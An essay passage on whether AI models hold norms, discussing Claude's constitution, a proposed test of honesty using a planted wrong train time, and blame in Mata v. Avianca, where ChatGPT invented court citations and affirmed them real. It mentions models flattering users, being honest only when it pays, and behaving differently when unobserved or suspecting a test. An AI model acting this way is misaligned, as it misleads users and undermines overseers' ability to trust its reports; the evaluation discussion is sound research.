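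In Sellars's terms, the constitution mostly sets out how Claude ought to be, which implies that Anthropic's staff ought to train it to be that way. A half-trained model that flatters a user fails to meet the constitution's standard of honesty, even if the model doesn't hold that standard yet. If the standard applied only to models that already held it, the trainers would have no error to correct.

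The document doesn't get authority simply because a developer wrote it. Suppose another company wrote a constitution that required its model to deceive customers about refunds. A model that told them the truth would violate its constitution but do the right thing. As in the case of the rook and the kidnapper, a standard for judging behaviour isn't necessarily a good reason to behave that way.

If Claude says that it shares the values in the constitution, this is weak evidence that it holds them, because Anthropic trained it on the document. A person can recite the Highway Code and still drive badly. The constitution acknowledges that this training also makes Claude's endorsement poor evidence that Anthropic has got the values right.

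Better evidence would come from how a model treats its own departures from a norm. To test for honesty, researchers could have a model help plan a journey and slip a wrong train time into one of its earlier answers. The user thanks it and moves on to hotels. A model that holds the norm should mention the error if it comes across the correct timetable, without waiting for a complaint. The researchers could then vary the case:

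- The user wrongly "corrects" a time that was right. A model that merely defers to complaints will accept false corrections as readily as true ones.
- Admitting the error makes the model fail a task or lowers its rating. If it then keeps quiet, it may have been honest only when honesty paid.
- The error is of a kind that its training is unlikely to have covered, such as a misleading chart rather than a false sentence.
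- The model has good reason to believe that nobody will check. This is difficult to arrange, because a model may suspect a test.

The false corrections apply the distinction between what is correct and what seems correct, and they separate a model that cares about the train time from one that has learned to apologise. Changing the rewards would help distinguish acceptance of a norm from the burglar's kind of compliance.

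If the model succeeded in all these cases, we could justifiably say that it holds the norm, at least in the sense that it corrects its own departures from it. Success would also be good evidence that the model accepts the norm, though a sceptic could always suggest another incentive that the researchers hadn't removed. People have the same doubt about one another, and usually drop it once someone has been honest even though it harmed his own interests.

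### Wrong, but not to blame

Calling an output wrong means saying that it departs from a standard. Blaming the system that produced it also implies that the system should have done better and is responsible for not doing so. When a thermostat fails, the appropriate response is to repair it rather than blame it, however wrong the temperature is.

Even for people, a mistake doesn't always justify blame. Fleig-Goldstein describes a driver who breaks the speed limit because he misses a change in it. If another car was overtaking dangerously and took all his attention, we should excuse him. If he was preoccupied with trouble at work, he deserves a ticket. If he was drunk, and does the same thing twice more, he should lose his licence.

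Fleig-Goldstein suggests that whether we excuse or blame a person for a failure depends mainly on whether he could reasonably be expected to overcome the limitation that caused it. On this account, someone whose limitation prevents him from improving enough counts as incompetent and is no longer accountable. This is hard to accept for the drunk driver, whom most people would blame more than the preoccupied one. He could presumably have left his car at home before he started drinking, so taking away his licence seems compatible with blaming him.

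The classification is still useful for AI because a model's limitations may be unlike any that people have. We can usually tell how much to blame a driver for being tired, but we have no settled response to a model that loses track of facts in the middle of a long document. Fleig-Goldstein adds that what we tolerate should depend on the task, so an error rate unacceptable in a pocket calculator might be acceptable in a model for some kinds of work.

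Sarma holds that models bear no responsibility, which rests entirely with the people who design, deploy and operate them. Sarma's example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and received the reply that they were. Sarma describes the error as the lawyers' mistake about what sort of thing they were consulting.

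That was one error, but the citations were also false, and would have been even if the lawyers had caught them in time. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Nobody needed to decide whether ChatGPT held a norm of honesty to see that the citations were wrong or that the lawyers should have looked them up. If a later model did hold that norm, it might deserve some of the blame for breaking it, but the lawyers would still have to check the citations, as they would if a junior colleague had drafted the brief.
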